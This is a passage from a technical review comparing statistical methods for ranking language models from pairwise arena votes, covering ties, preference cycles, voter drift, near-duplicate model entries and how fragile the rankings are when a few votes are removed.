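| Elo with ties as half-wins | 0.914 | – | 0.936 | 0.942 | 0.855 |

The first four methods have identical scores because they all reproduced the accuracy ranking exactly on every competition. For Rank Centrality and HodgeRank, this follows from how the researchers built the comparisons. If a tie counts as half a win, a model's share of wins against another is 1/2 plus half the difference in their accuracies. The more accurate of two models therefore has the better result against every opponent. Both methods must then rank it higher, and so must Saaty's eigenvector method and logarithmic least squares if they use the same shares. Majority preferences also cannot form a cycle. Because the perfect agreement follows from algebra, it gives no evidence about how these methods would handle conflicting votes.

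Dropping the ties removes this guarantee, and Bradley–Terry can then disagree with accuracy no matter how many trials there are. The paper gives an example with three models, here called P, Q and R, and eight questions. Only P solves three of them, P and Q both solve another three, and Q and R both solve the last two. P is the most accurate, with six correct answers to Q's five and R's two. Without ties, P beats Q 3–2 and R 6–2, while Q beats R 3–0. Bradley–Terry ranks Q about 5 Elo points above P because Q won every untied comparison with R. Counting ties as half-wins changes Q's score against R to 5.5–2.5 and puts P back in first place, as the theorem on even matching requires.

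Elo's low score on the four competitions together probably has a different cause. Elo processes the questions in order, so if the researchers joined the competitions end to end, the last one would have the most influence.

The rankings were much less certain with one trial per question. On the 120 questions from all four competitions, ranking models by their accuracy in a single trial gave an average correlation of 0.865 with the 80-trial reference, which means that about 13 of the 190 pairs of models were in the wrong order. Rank Centrality, PageRank and the spectral method also scored 0.865, while HodgeRank scored 0.862 on win rates and 0.860 on log-odds. The worst method scored 0.783. The differences among the better methods were far smaller than the error from using a single trial.

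For Elo, the paper instead compares single-trial rankings with Elo's own ranking from all 80 trials. The correlation was 0.807 for one version of Elo and 0.865 for accuracy, so Elo was also less stable.

Every model answered every question, so none of these results show how a method handles missing pairs, the main difficulty in ranking models in an arena.

### Four methods on arena votes

*Ranking Unraveled* compared Elo, Glicko, Bradley–Terry and a random walk on real arena data. The random walk moves towards the winner of a randomly chosen match with probability 0.8. The arena dataset has 57 models and 244,978 matches, spread very unevenly, with between 954 and 30,416 matches per model. A second, balanced dataset has 11 models and 2,858 matches, with between 501 and 529 per model.

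The tests used two measures. The first is how often the ranking lists models in the order A, B, C when A beat B and B beat C. The second is the F1 score for predicting a quarter of the matches from the other three quarters, where 1 means every prediction was correct.

| Method | Triples in order, arena | Triples in order, balanced | F1, arena | F1, balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 77.3% | 56.7% | 0.82 | 0.87 |
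| Elo | 68.2% | 52.5% | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Glicko | 56.5% | 53.3% | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Random walk | 51.4% | 51.7% | 0.77 | 0.88 |

The methods scored similarly on the balanced dataset. Their percentages correspond to 68, 63, 64 and 62 of the 120 triples, so Bradley–Terry may lead Elo by only five triples. The Spearman correlations between the methods' rankings were at least 0.89 on this dataset but fell as low as 0.74 on the arena data, where uneven matching made the choice of method matter more.

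Elo had the best F1 score on the arena data, but this doesn't show that it was best at picking winners. The score, as *Ranking Unraveled* defines it, compares the expected number of wins for each pair with the actual number. A method that expects 60 wins when a model gets 50 still scores about 0.91. Elo's score also varied more than Glicko's or the random walk's across 100 settings for each method. *Ranking Unraveled* advises against Elo and recommends Glicko for large, uneven datasets.

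The low score for Bradley–Terry is puzzling. Its F1 score for GPT-4 Turbo, which had 12,288 wins and 3,979 losses, was 0.82, compared with 0.95 for Elo. The researchers attribute this to Bradley–Terry overestimating models whose wins greatly outnumber their losses. But fitting the method makes each model's expected wins equal its actual wins in the training data, so it shouldn't overestimate a strong model's total, though it can be wrong about individual pairs. A better explanation may be the treatment of ties or a difference between the training and test matches.

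The random walk's poor result on the arena data is only weak evidence about how well Rank Centrality would do. As in PageRank, each step of this walk follows one of the current model's own matches, which favours models that have played more. If all the models were equally strong, the one with 30,416 matches would score about 32 times as high as the one with 954, whereas Rank Centrality would score them equally. In the balanced data, where the models had played almost the same number of matches, the random walk's ranking had a correlation of 0.97 with Bradley–Terry's.

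### Ranking research papers from 5% of the pairs

In *From Isolated Scoring to Collaborative Ranking*, a study of automated peer review, Zheng, Yao and colleagues (2026) compared eight ranking methods on data with many missing pairs. They trained a language model with 7 billion parameters to pick the better of two research papers from their titles and abstracts, and tested it on 634 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine learning conference. The model judged about 10,000 of the 200,661 possible pairs, or roughly 32 pairs per paper. The researchers chose some pairs for their similar topics and others at random. They used each method to turn the model's choices into a ranking, which they compared with the average scores from human reviewers.

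| Method | Spearman correlation with human scores | Pairs in the right order | Quality of the top 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eigenvector centrality | 0.407 | 64.4% | 0.458 |
| PageRank | 0.409 | 64.5% | 0.541 |
| Bradley–Terry, maximum likelihood | 0.409 | 64.5% | 0.708 |
| Bradley–Terry with a prior | 0.412 | 64.6% | 0.586 |

Over the whole list, the choice of method hardly mattered, even with 95% of the pairs missing. Of the other four methods, only HITS, another way to score the nodes in a network, was clearly worse (a correlation of 0.364). The quality of the judge mattered far more, since the same language model produced a Bradley–Terry ranking with a correlation of only 0.084 before training. Using only random pairs or only pairs on similar topics at the ranking stage lowered the correlation by less than 0.01.

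The methods differed more in their top 20 papers. The measure in the last column is higher when a method places papers with high reviewer ratings near the top of its ranking. Maximum likelihood scored 0.708 and eigenvector centrality 0.458. But adding a prior to Bradley–Terry, which only pulls extreme ratings towards the middle, lowered its score by 0.12, almost as much as the remaining gap to eigenvector centrality. With so few papers, moving a handful of them can change the score a lot.

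Unbeaten papers may also have affected the top of the ranking. Zheng and colleagues have only one verdict per pair, so a paper could win every comparison. That would violate Ford's condition, and the paper's maximum-likelihood rating would then depend on when the software stopped.

Unlike Saaty's method, this eigenvector method uses a network whose links record only which paper won, not by how much, and it has no equivalent of Harker's correction for missing pairs. The result shows that eigenvector scores can still work when many comparisons are missing, at least when all the items have similar numbers of comparisons. In an arena those numbers vary widely, so the result may not apply there.

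### The missing test on arena votes

None of the studies reviewed here applied Saaty's eigenvector method to an incomplete matrix of win ratios from arena votes. The tennis studies used incomplete win-ratio matrices, but compared the resulting rankings with one another and did not test their predictions on new matches. The closest test on AI data used HodgeRank on log-odds, a form of logarithmic least squares, but those data had no missing pairs. *Is Elo Rating Reliable?* left out ranking methods such as Rank Centrality partly because they typically can't predict win probabilities. That reason need not rule out a matrix method, since the ratio of two priority weights estimates the odds.

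To test the weights directly, an analyst could hide some of the arena votes, compute weights from the rest, and predict the hidden votes with $w_i/(w_i + w_j)$. The analyst should hide every vote on some of the pairs while keeping the comparison graph connected. Hiding individual votes at random would make the test too easy, because the remaining votes would still show how most pairs had fared. In Ameli and colleagues' data on 129 chatbots, 3,455 pairs had votes, so hiding a tenth of them would leave about 345 pairs to predict. The analyst could then repeat the test with a different tenth.

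Pairs hidden at random would still differ from the pairs that are really missing, many of which match an old model with a new one. A harder version of the test would hide all matches between models released far apart in time.

The test should include Harker's matrix, logarithmic least squares with and without precision weights, Rank Centrality and Bradley–Terry. It should treat ties and one-sided records the same way for every method, or the results will partly reflect the rule for filling in entries. The eigenvector method tends to stretch the gaps between models, which could make its predictions too confident even if its ranking is right. To correct for this, the analyst could multiply each method's log-weights by a single factor, chosen on a separate set of hidden pairs, and report the log loss before and after.

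The differences in log loss between methods are likely to be small. Suppose one method predicts the true win probabilities and another misjudges every gap between evenly matched models by 10 Elo points. It would take about 43,000 independent votes for the difference in their log loss to reach three standard errors. A tenth of the votes in Ameli and colleagues' data is about three times that number. But votes on the same pair share the same prediction error, so the number of hidden pairs also matters. The analyst should therefore calculate the margin of error by resampling whole pairs.

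## Where evaluating models differs from a tournament

In an arena, the winner is the answer that one voter prefers on one prompt, whereas the rules of tennis decide who has won a match. The French government runs an arena for French-language prompts. Its leaderboard, public since November 2025, also uses Bradley–Terry. According to *compar:IA* (2026), the rankings depend on which prompts people write, who visits the site and who chooses to vote, so readers should treat them as "indicative rather than definitive".

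### How consistent results produce a cycle

Suppose that A, B and C answer equal numbers of code, fiction and mathematics prompts, and that Bradley–Terry is exactly true for each kind. On code, the strengths of A, B and C are 9, 3 and 1. On fiction, B has 9, C has 3 and A has 1. On mathematics, C has 9, A has 3 and B has 1. With 40 votes for each pair on each kind of prompt, the expected results are:

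| Pair | Code | Fiction | Mathematics | All prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 30–10 | 4–36 | 30–10 | 64–56 |
| B against C | 30–10 | 30–10 | 4–36 | 64–56 |
| C against A | 4–36 | 30–10 | 30–10 | 64–56 |

Each kind of prompt gives a perfectly consistent matrix, but the pooled votes form a cycle, and both Bradley–Terry and the matrix methods rate the three models as equal. Those ratings don't help a programmer, for whom A is 191 Elo points better than B.

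Now suppose the number of code prompts doubles. A then beats B 94–66, B beats C 94–66 and A beats C 92–68. The cycle has disappeared and A leads B by 38 rating points, although none of the models has changed.

Cycles can be much stronger if the pairs meet on different prompts. If A met B only on code, B met C only on fiction, and C met A only on mathematics, then A would beat B, B would beat C, and C would beat A, each by three to one. Something similar could happen in an arena if the mix of prompts changes while models come and go. An analyst who finds a cycle should therefore split the votes by kind of prompt before averaging them, because averaging would hide the conflict.

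Some cycles remain even when every pair is compared on the same prompt. In *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs*, Huang, Sun and Yang (2026) have a language model judge every pair of answers to a single prompt. They check the resulting comparison graph for cycles and for contradictory ties, where A ties with B and B ties with C, but A and C do not tie. Their method rewords each prompt in several ways, discards the versions whose graphs contain too many contradictions, and fits ratings to the remaining graphs.

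Discarding contradictory graphs necessarily makes the remaining data more consistent, so the drop in cycles doesn't show that the ranking is more accurate. Contradictory ties also aren't necessarily mistakes. Under Rao and Kupper's threshold model, if A is slightly better than B and B is slightly better than C, a judge can call both pairs ties but still prefer A to C, because only the combined difference is large enough to notice.

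### Judges who change while the models stay the same

Arena fits all its votes together partly because most models do not change, but the voters might change. Chen and colleagues looked for a change in the voters in a public log of 1.8 million battles from April 2023 to August 2024. They used only votes where both models were either dated versions that companies publish as unchanging or open-weight models with fixed weights, and excluded 23 model names that could refer to different versions over time.

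For the same pair of frozen models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by an average of 1.71 percentage points a month. Fourteen pairs had at least 50 votes in both mid-2023 and 2024, and the share rose in all fourteen, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. Voters' choices between the two answers were much steadier. In 2024, the stronger model won 66.5% of decisive votes, with no trend over the year. Its share had fallen during 2023, but only 8% of the votes came from that year, and they covered a small set of early models.

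Harder prompts or a different set of voters could also explain the rise. The rise was almost as large, at 1.63 points a month, after the researchers controlled for the prompts' language, subject and difficulty. It was 1.90 points a month when they compared each voter only with the same voter's earlier votes. Voters who arrived later were also harsher from their first recorded vote. This evidence suggests that the rise came from the voters rather than the prompts. However, the log identifies voters only by network address, and it contains no prompt text, so the prompts may have become harder in ways that the controls missed.

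The models improved over the same period, and a typical model from August 2024 would be expected to score about 78% against one from May 2023. Yet the share of "both are bad" votes barely changed, from 19.4% in the first month to 20.6% in the last, perhaps because voters' standards rose too.

Voters' rising standards have little effect on a rating that uses only decisive votes, but they can shrink the stronger model's lead if "both are bad" votes count as half-wins. Suppose the stronger model in a pair wins 66.5% of decisive votes, and 19% of all votes are ordinary ties. If the share of "both are bad" votes rises from 15.5% to 23.3%, the model's lead under the half-win rule falls from 76 Elo points to 67. Using only decisive votes, the lead is 119 points in both cases.

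Frozen models also let evaluators tell a change in the judges from a change in a model. For each of 18 frozen models, Chen and colleagues estimated the monthly drift from pairs that did not include that model, then subtracted it from the model's results. This reduced the average rise in "both are bad" votes from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. If a hosted model's results worsen much faster than those of the frozen models, the company has probably changed it, or the new prompts suit it less well. Chess has no equivalent check, because no player is guaranteed to stay at the same strength.

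### What a draw means

In chess, a draw is evidence that two players are close in strength. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the same is true in arenas, using about 160,000 battles between chatbots, search agents and models that interpret images. Four rating systems, including Elo and an online version of Bradley–Terry, predicted each result before updating their ratings.

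When the systems ignored draws in their updates, their predictions improved in 11 of 12 combinations of system and dataset, even though they still had to predict draws. The gains were small. Elo's accuracy on the search data rose from 43.9% to 45.0%, and the other systems generally gained less. Leaving out the same number of randomly chosen battles made almost no difference, so having fewer updates doesn't explain the improvement.

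The researchers then had GPT-4.1 rate the difficulty and subjectivity of 3,000 prompts from 0 to 5. Draws were 37% more likely than usual on the easiest prompts and 35% more likely on the most objective ones. The gap between the two models' ratings had little effect on how often they drew. In the tenth of battles with the largest gaps, draws were only 4% to 11% less likely than usual.

A draw in an arena may therefore reflect the prompt more than the models. If every pair gets a similar mix of prompts, counting draws as half-wins shrinks all the gaps between models by a similar proportion and has little effect on the order. But if one pair gets easier prompts, the two models will look closer in strength than they are.

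Dropping draws is not always safer. In the earlier example with eight mathematics questions, it moved Q above P, although P had answered more questions correctly. Tang and colleagues also do not distinguish ties between good answers from "both are bad" votes, though the two probably have different causes.

"Both are bad" votes do contain information about absolute quality. To use it, Frick, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt-to-Leaderboard*, add an imaginary bad model with a strength of 1. The probability that a voter rejects both A and B is then

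$$P(\text{both bad}) = \frac{1}{1 + \gamma_A + \gamma_B}.$$

If two models each had a strength of 2, both would be rejected together 20% of the time. If each had a strength of 4, this would happen 11% of the time. An ordinary Bradley–Terry fit cannot distinguish these cases, because the ratio of strengths is 1 in both.

Rising standards among voters would distort this absolute scale. If the share of "both are bad" votes for a frozen pair of models rose from 15.5% to 23.3% while the ratio of the two models' strengths stayed the same, both would appear to lose 88 Elo points. The analyst would have to use other frozen pairs to correct for the drift.

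### Copies, chosen entries and rematches

A tennis player enters a tournament once, but a company can enter several versions of nearly the same AI model. The extra versions do not bias other models' ratings if the Bradley–Terry model is true, but they can if the results contain a cycle.

A, B and C had equal ratings in the example with equal numbers of code, fiction and mathematics prompts. Adding an exact copy of A, with 120 votes for every pair, gives C two opponents that it beats and B two that beat it. Bradley–Terry and logarithmic least squares then both put C about 6 Elo points above A and its copy, and B about 6 points below them. Halving the weight of votes in comparisons with A or its copy makes all the ratings equal again. On a real leaderboard, the difficulty would be deciding which versions are similar enough to count as copies.

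Near-identical versions of one model can also take several of the top places. In *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026) fitted one Bradley–Terry ranking to about 89,000 decisive arena votes on 52 models. Three of the top five models were versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The private testing that Singh and colleagues criticised lets a company see results before choosing which version of its model to enter. A matrix method would not remove the luck in that choice, because lucky votes would also raise the chosen version's win ratios. A fair score would use only votes cast after the company chose.

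Anyone with enough computing power can run an old open-weight model again and compare it with new ones, whereas a tennis champion who retired decades ago can never play today's number one at full strength. A gap in the old model's row of the matrix therefore often reflects a decision about cost. This doesn't apply to a hosted model that its maker has withdrawn and no one else can run. A new comparison would use today's prompts and voters, so it would show which model people prefer now, not which they would have preferred in 2023.

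Extra comparisons are expensive when people do the judging. In Ameli and colleagues' data, 4,801 pairs had no votes. Collecting 1,000 votes for each would take 4.8 million votes, more than three times as many as the dataset contains. Automated judging is cheaper, partly because each answer can be reused. Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested 22 models on 750 prompts. If each model answers each prompt once, the resulting 16,500 answers are enough to compare every pair on every prompt, though each judge has to make 173,250 comparisons.

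### Voters with strong and weak preferences

An evaluator can have models repeat a comparison any number of times, but voters rarely repeat one. Aiyer and Shao (2026) show in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* why this matters when some people's preferences are stronger than others'. They want to rank models by how much users value them on average (their average utility). They assume that the log-odds of a user's vote are proportional to the difference in utility between the two answers.

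Suppose 60% of users choose X over Y with odds of 8 to 1, and the other 40% choose Y over X with odds of 64 to 1. If each person votes once, X wins 54% of the votes. But the first group prefers X by three doublings and the second prefers Y by six, so X's average lead is

$$0.6 \times 3 - 0.4 \times 6 = -0.6,$$

which means that Y has the higher average utility. One vote per person cannot reveal this, however many people vote. The same 54% could come from a population in which everyone slightly prefers X.

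Repeated votes by the same person on the same task can reveal the strength of the preference. If a user chooses X in W of d comparisons, one of Aiyer and Shao's methods estimates the log-odds as

$$H_W - H_{d-W}, \qquad H_k = 1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \dots + \tfrac{1}{k}, \quad H_0 = 0.$$

With one comparison per user, the estimate is always 1 or –1, so its average depends only on which model won more votes. With more comparisons, the average gets closer to the true log-odds. In the example, it starts to favour Y once each user has made 14 comparisons. Aiyer and Shao prove that the number of repetitions needed in the worst case grows with the logarithm of 1/Δ, where Δ is the smallest gap in average utility between any two models. In the arena's January 2024 data, 90,000 users cast 240,000 votes, an average of fewer than three each.

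It is debatable whether a leaderboard should rank by average utility. The calculation assumes that people who vote more consistently also care more about the difference, but they may find that difference easier to see. It also lets a minority with strong preferences outweigh a majority with weaker ones.

### Groups left out of the top places

*Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) raises an objection from social choice theory, which studies how to combine the preferences of people who disagree. Suppose 60% of users rank six models a, b, c, d, e, f, and the other 40% rank them in exactly the opposite order. Each model then beats every later one 60–40, so Bradley–Terry ranks them from a to f. The top three models are therefore the minority's three least favourite.

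The researchers also construct a second population with exactly the same pairwise results, but in which every user's favourite is a, b or c, so the top three serve everyone well. No method that uses only pairwise results can distinguish the two populations, so replacing Bradley–Terry with Saaty's eigenvector, least squares or Rank Centrality would not help.

Haghtalab and colleagues propose a test called local stability. The top k models are stable if no model outside them is preferred to all k by more than 1/k of users. In the first population, 40% of users, more than a third, prefer f to all of the top three, so the top three are unstable. Replacing c with f would make them stable, since every user's favourite would then be included. A full ranking is locally stable if its top k models are stable for every k.

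The method builds a ranking in rounds. Each round asks users to compare pairs of models, identifies users who are poorly served by the models chosen so far, and adds models that represent them. One version has a mathematical guarantee, but it is too loose to rule out anything for a top ten, because it allows the group that prefers an excluded model to be about 64 times the stable limit. A simpler version adds one model at a time and has no strong guarantee, but did slightly better in tests.

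To try the methods on realistic preferences, the researchers simulated voters from a dataset of about 140,000 arena votes. They took the 20 highest-rated models and fitted a Bradley–Terry ranking to each of the 20 largest categories of prompts. Each simulated voter's ranking varied randomly around one of these category rankings. When the variation was small, the overall Bradley–Terry ranking failed the test for the top four and the top five. With more variation it failed only for the top five, and with the most variation it passed throughout. Both new methods passed every time.

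The failures seem to come mostly from near-copies. A March 2025 preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro led two categories that together had 30% of the votes but ranked only sixth overall, while the released version ranked first. The 30% share is above the limits for the top four and top five (25% and 20%) but not the limit for the top three (33%), which matches the failures when voters varied little. If the two versions counted as one model, no model outside the top four would lead categories with more than about 4% of the votes. The objection still holds in principle, but this simulation is weak evidence that the arena's top places leave out a sizeable group.

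The new methods would also require an arena that chooses each voter's next comparison using earlier answers, so they cannot run on votes already collected. In one run, the version with a guarantee used 39,080 simulated voters, half of whom made at least 24 comparisons. The simpler version used 74,150 voters, with a median of five comparisons.

### How much voters disagree

Two other studies report much greater disagreement, but neither separates it well from noise. *Personalized Benchmarking* computed separate rankings for 115 arena users who had each voted at least 25 times. The average correlation between a user's ranking and the overall ranking was 0.04 with Bradley–Terry and 0.43 with Elo. A typical user wrote a few dozen prompts, while the 20 models formed 190 pairs, so even a user who agreed completely with the overall ranking could produce a very different one by chance. A simulation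 in which every user shared the overall preferences would show how low a correlation to expect from noise alone.

Moondra and colleagues grouped votes by language and type of task. They found much larger rating gaps within language groups than in the overall ranking, and concluded that disagreement between groups had hidden consistent preferences. But they included groups with as few as 50 votes and scored each group's ranking on the same votes used to fit it. Connecting 52 models takes at least 51 links, so 50 votes are too few. Small samples also tend to produce one-sided records and therefore extreme ratings.

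They also found that 72% of decisive votes were cancelled by opposite votes on the same pair. This would happen if the winner of each pair got about 64% of the votes, because the other 36% would cancel an equal number. Votes could split this way even if every voter had the same probabilities of choosing each model, so the figure doesn't show that voters strongly disagree.

One proposed alternative to a single overall ranking is a small set of rankings. A vote counts as covered if at least one ranking in the set gives the actual winner a high enough probability. Five rankings covered over 96% of votes, compared with 21% for the overall ranking at the same threshold. But high coverage is easy to achieve, because any ranking with wide gaps between models, together with its exact reverse, would cover nearly every vote. A better test would choose a ranking for each new vote based on its language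 and task, before seeing who won.

### Rankings that depend on the prompt

The main argument for a single scale is that it is simple and, as *Is Elo Rating Reliable?* found, predicts arena votes about as well as more flexible ratings. But none of the ratings in that comparison used the prompt, which could help predict which answer a voter will prefer.

A separate leaderboard for each kind of prompt would need far more votes. Frick and colleagues estimate that a stable ranking for questions about SQL, a database language, takes 3,000 to 5,000 votes. Only 0.6% of arena prompts are about SQL, so collecting that many would take close to a million votes in total. At that rate, Text Arena's nine million votes would include about 55,000 on SQL, or fewer than one for each possible pair of its 422 models, so a matrix for SQL alone would be mostly empty.

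Frick and colleagues instead trained a language model to produce a Bradley–Terry score for every model on a given prompt. Because it can learn from similar prompts, it does not need a separate set of votes for each category. They trained several sizes of this system on up to 1.5 million votes covering 130 models, then tested them on 41,507 other votes. The best version's improvement over a single overall ranking was several times that ranking's improvement over coin tossing. A single scale therefore predicts well only compared with other methods that ignore the prompt.

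The benefit to users was smaller. In January 2025, the researchers entered four versions of the system in the arena as models. Each version sent every prompt to whichever of 34 models it ranked highest for that prompt, and all four scored higher than the best single model. The top version led by 25 Elo points, or 54% of votes. When the researchers compared each one's score in its worst category instead of its overall score, the lead was 51 points, or 57% of votes. The best single model was thus a reasonable choice for most prompts, but less so for someone who worked mainly in one of its weak categories.

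The system can also rank models for a particular user or company. It predicts the results for each prompt in their history, averages the predictions and fits a new Bradley–Terry ranking to the averages. For mathematics prompts and prompts in Chinese, 100 to 250 prompts were enough to come close to the ranking from actual votes. This averaging can still hide cycles. With equal numbers of code, fiction and mathematics prompts, it would rate A, B and C as equal again. Because the predictions depend on the prompt but not the voter, the system gives the same ranking to two people who ask the same question but want different kinds of answer.

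## Using a matrix ranking to check a leaderboard

Nobody has yet shown that a matrix ranking predicts arena votes better than Bradley–Terry, but Arena publishes enough votes for outsiders to compute both rankings and see where they differ.

### Preparing the votes

The analyst first fixes the period and the model versions, so that each name refers to one unchanging model. If the site changed during the period, as LMArena did when it launched a new interface on 27 May 2025 (LMArena, 2025), it is safer to analyse the votes before and after the change separately.

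Arena releases only a fraction of its votes, so a matrix ranking of the released votes could differ from the published ratings just because it uses less data. The analyst should instead compare the matrix ranking with a Bradley–Terry model refitted to the same votes, with the same rule for ties.

The analyst next tests whether the comparison graph is connected and whether the results satisfy Ford's condition. Another useful check is to look for any single link whose removal would split the graph, because every comparison between models on opposite sides depends on that one pair. The analyst then fills the matrix with win ratios, adding a few wins to each side so that one-sided records give finite ratios, and weights each entry by its precision.

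### Listing the disagreements

The analyst computes four rankings: Bradley–Terry, precision-weighted least squares, the eigenvector of Harker's matrix, and Rank Centrality with each pair's moves multiplied by its vote count. The first list contains every pair of models that at least one other method orders differently from Bradley–Terry.

This list is empty for the four-model example. The votes contain a strong cycle, and each method has to reduce these conflicting results to one number per model, but all four methods happen to give the order B, A, C, D.

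The check therefore needs a second list, containing pairs whose direct results contradict the Bradley–Terry order or are far from the Bradley–Terry predictions. In the example, this list contains the three pairs in the cycle. B's result against C is about five standard errors from the prediction.

### Finding the cause

A and C show how to tell the possible causes apart. C won a higher share of its votes than A and beat A in their direct match, but Bradley–Terry ranks A first.

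| Possible cause | Test | Result for A and C |
|---|---|---|
| Too few votes | Is the direct result clearly different from an even split? | Yes, 60–30 is more than three standard errors away |
| Unequal opponents | Does the order by share of votes won change without opponents that only one of the two met? | Yes, without D it changes from C above A to A above C |
| A real cycle | Do reliable majorities form a loop that simulated Bradley–Terry votes rarely produce? | Yes, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A |

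The raw shares disagree with Bradley–Terry because the models faced unequal opponents. Bradley–Terry also contradicts the direct match between A and C, and this contradiction comes from the cycle, since A still ranks above C when D is left out. The next step is therefore to split the votes by kind of prompt.

On a real leaderboard, the causes can overlap. A retired model may have few votes, all against old opponents, and a cycle that includes it could be noise. Testing for small samples first makes sense because they can produce results that look like either of the other problems.

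A fair report on the example would rank D last and describe A, B and C as an unresolved cycle. It would also recommend collecting votes on A against D, because those votes could still move C above A.

### Resampling votes, sessions and users

An analyst can resample the votes and refit the ratings to see how much a ranking depends on which votes happened to arrive. Chatbot Arena once did this, and Zhao and colleagues did it with 100 resamples for SciArena. In the four-model example, redrawing the 90 votes for each pair would put B first roughly 60% of the time, A 30% and C 10%. D would almost always come last.

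This treats the votes as independent, but arena votes are not independent. On the new interface, a user can continue the conversation after voting, and both new models then receive the winning answer as context. LMArena found that about 70% of votes were the first in their session and that the longest session had 118 votes. Including the later votes lowered the scores of all the Gemini models and raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score.

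The remedy is to resample whole sessions instead of individual votes. The 2025 data identify sessions. An older Arena release of 33,000 conversations from 2023 also has anonymised user IDs, so an analyst can resample by user. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K* notes that prompts in an arena are almost never reused across pairs of models. Resampling by prompt therefore matters less there than in automated benchmarks, where every model answers the same prompts.

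*Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) uses a standard formula for the cost of such dependence. If clusters contain $m$ results on average and results in the same cluster have a correlation of ρ, the variance grows by a factor of

$$1 + (m-1)\rho.$$

MMLU-Pro is a knowledge test with 12,032 questions across 14 subjects. When the correction treated each subject as a cluster, those questions were no longer enough to separate three pairs of neighbouring models in the top ten.

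*What Proves You Wrong* (2026) measured how correlation between comparisons on the same topic affects Bradley–Terry ratings. It used 1,200 comparisons, six for each of 200 research topics. Resampling whole topics made the confidence intervals 11–27% wider than resampling single comparisons, which corresponds to a within-topic correlation of roughly 0.05 to 0.12. The four models ranked in the same order in all 10,000 resamples.

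The effect in an arena could be smaller. If 70% of votes are the first in their session, the average session has about 1.4 votes, and a correlation of 0.1 would widen the intervals by only 2%. But the formula assumes sessions of similar length, and a few very long ones could widen the intervals considerably more.

### Sets of ranks and partial rankings

Arena's rank spread uses a separate confidence interval for each model. If two ratings have independent errors and the same standard error, their 95% intervals stop overlapping when the gap between the ratings reaches 3.9 standard errors, although a gap of 2.8 is already significant when only that pair is tested. Requiring that the intervals not overlap is therefore conservative for any one pair, but it does not guarantee that all the rank spreads are right at once.

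*Prediction-Powered Ranking of Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Straitouri and colleagues, 2024) gives each model a set of possible ranks. With enough data, all the sets together contain the true ranks with a chosen probability, such as 95%. The method derives the sets from one confidence region for all the models' win rates, and treats two models as separated only if the region contains no point where their win rates are equal. It combines a few human votes with many judgments by a language model, and uses the human votes to correct the language model's errors. It doesn't assume Bradley–Terry, but its win rates are against a randomly chosen opponent, so uneven matching would need a further correction.

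Another approach is to leave models tied until the votes justify separating them. *Learning when to rank* (Morel-Balbi and Kirkley, 2025) adds a prior to Bradley–Terry that allows any number of distinct ranks, with everything at the same rank sharing one strength. Extra ranks improve the fit but usually lower the prior probability, so the method merges neighbouring ranks when the loss of fit is small enough. In data on a wolf pack, it tied the second and third animals, the sixth to ninth, and the eleventh and twelfth.

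In the four-model example, this method would tie A, B and C and put D below them. Giving the three models equal strength lowers the log-likelihood by only 0.46, and the tied ranking scores about 20 times better on the method's criterion than the full order.

The tie is sensible, but it could mislead a reader into thinking that the three models are hard to tell apart, when voters had clear preferences in all three matches. With ten times as many votes in the same proportions, the method would no longer tie all three, though the cycle would be just as strong. A partial ranking should therefore come with a measure of the inconsistency.

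### Removing a handful of votes

Resampling shows how typical changes in the votes would affect the ranking. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) looked for the worst case. For two neighbouring models, they estimated how much each vote affects the gap between them, removed the votes that most favoured the higher-ranked model, and refitted Bradley–Terry to confirm that the order had changed.

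In a set of 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes, removing two (0.003%) moved GPT-4-1106-preview past GPT-4-0125-preview into first place. Both votes were losses by GPT-4-1106-preview to much weaker models, Vicuna 13B and StripedHyena 7B. Removing three votes changed the top five.

*A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi, 2026) extended the method to added and reversed votes. The table shows how many vote changes it took in each study to replace the top competitor.

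| Data | Votes or games | Removals, Huang and colleagues | Removals, Oyarhoseini and colleagues | Reversals, Oyarhoseini and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 57,477 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| NBA basketball | 109,892 | 17 | 24 | 15 |
| WebDev Arena | 10,501 | 18 | 179 | 12 |
| MT-bench, human judges | 3,355 | 92 | 92 | 46 |
| Tennis | 278 | 6 | 6 | 3 |

These numbers are upper limits, because neither search is guaranteed to find the smallest possible set. Reversing a vote has about the same effect as removing two, so the 12 reversals for WebDev Arena suggest that far fewer than 179 removals would be enough.

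The small percentages are less alarming than they look, because for a lead of a given number of standard errors, the percentage of votes that must be removed to erase it falls as votes accumulate, even though the count rises. Suppose two models meet directly $n$ times and one leads by $z$ standard errors. Removing about $z\sqrt{n}$ of the leader's wins makes them level. For a lead of two standard errors, that is 200 of 10,000 votes (2%), or 2,000 of a million (0.2%).

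If removing two votes changes which model ranks first, that mainly shows that the top two were almost tied. For a model with 3,000 votes and a typical mix of opponents, removing one loss to an opponent it should beat 90% of the time raises its rating by about a quarter of an Elo point, while the standard error of that rating is about 7 points. Huang and colleagues suggest that expert judges and careful prompts made MT-bench more robust, but MT-bench has only six models, so a wide gap at the top may be enough to explain its robustness.

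Confidence intervals help, but they don't remove the problem. Oyarhoseini and colleagues also required the lower model's whole interval to rise above that of the model it overtook. This took about 13 times as many changes on average as reversing the order alone. For ranks 22 and 23 in the Chatbot Arena data, it meant removing 19 votes instead of 2, still only 0.03% of the total. Someone who can choose which votes to change can create a false but apparently significant lead. Random changes of the same size had almost no effect on the overall order.

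Removing a whole model can change the ranking more. In the same data, deleting the most influential model and its matches (6.2% of the total) changed the ranks of 28 other models, one of them by 10 places. An analyst could repeat the check with each model left out in turn, which would also show which rankings depend on a particular opponent.

### Are spectral rankings less fragile?

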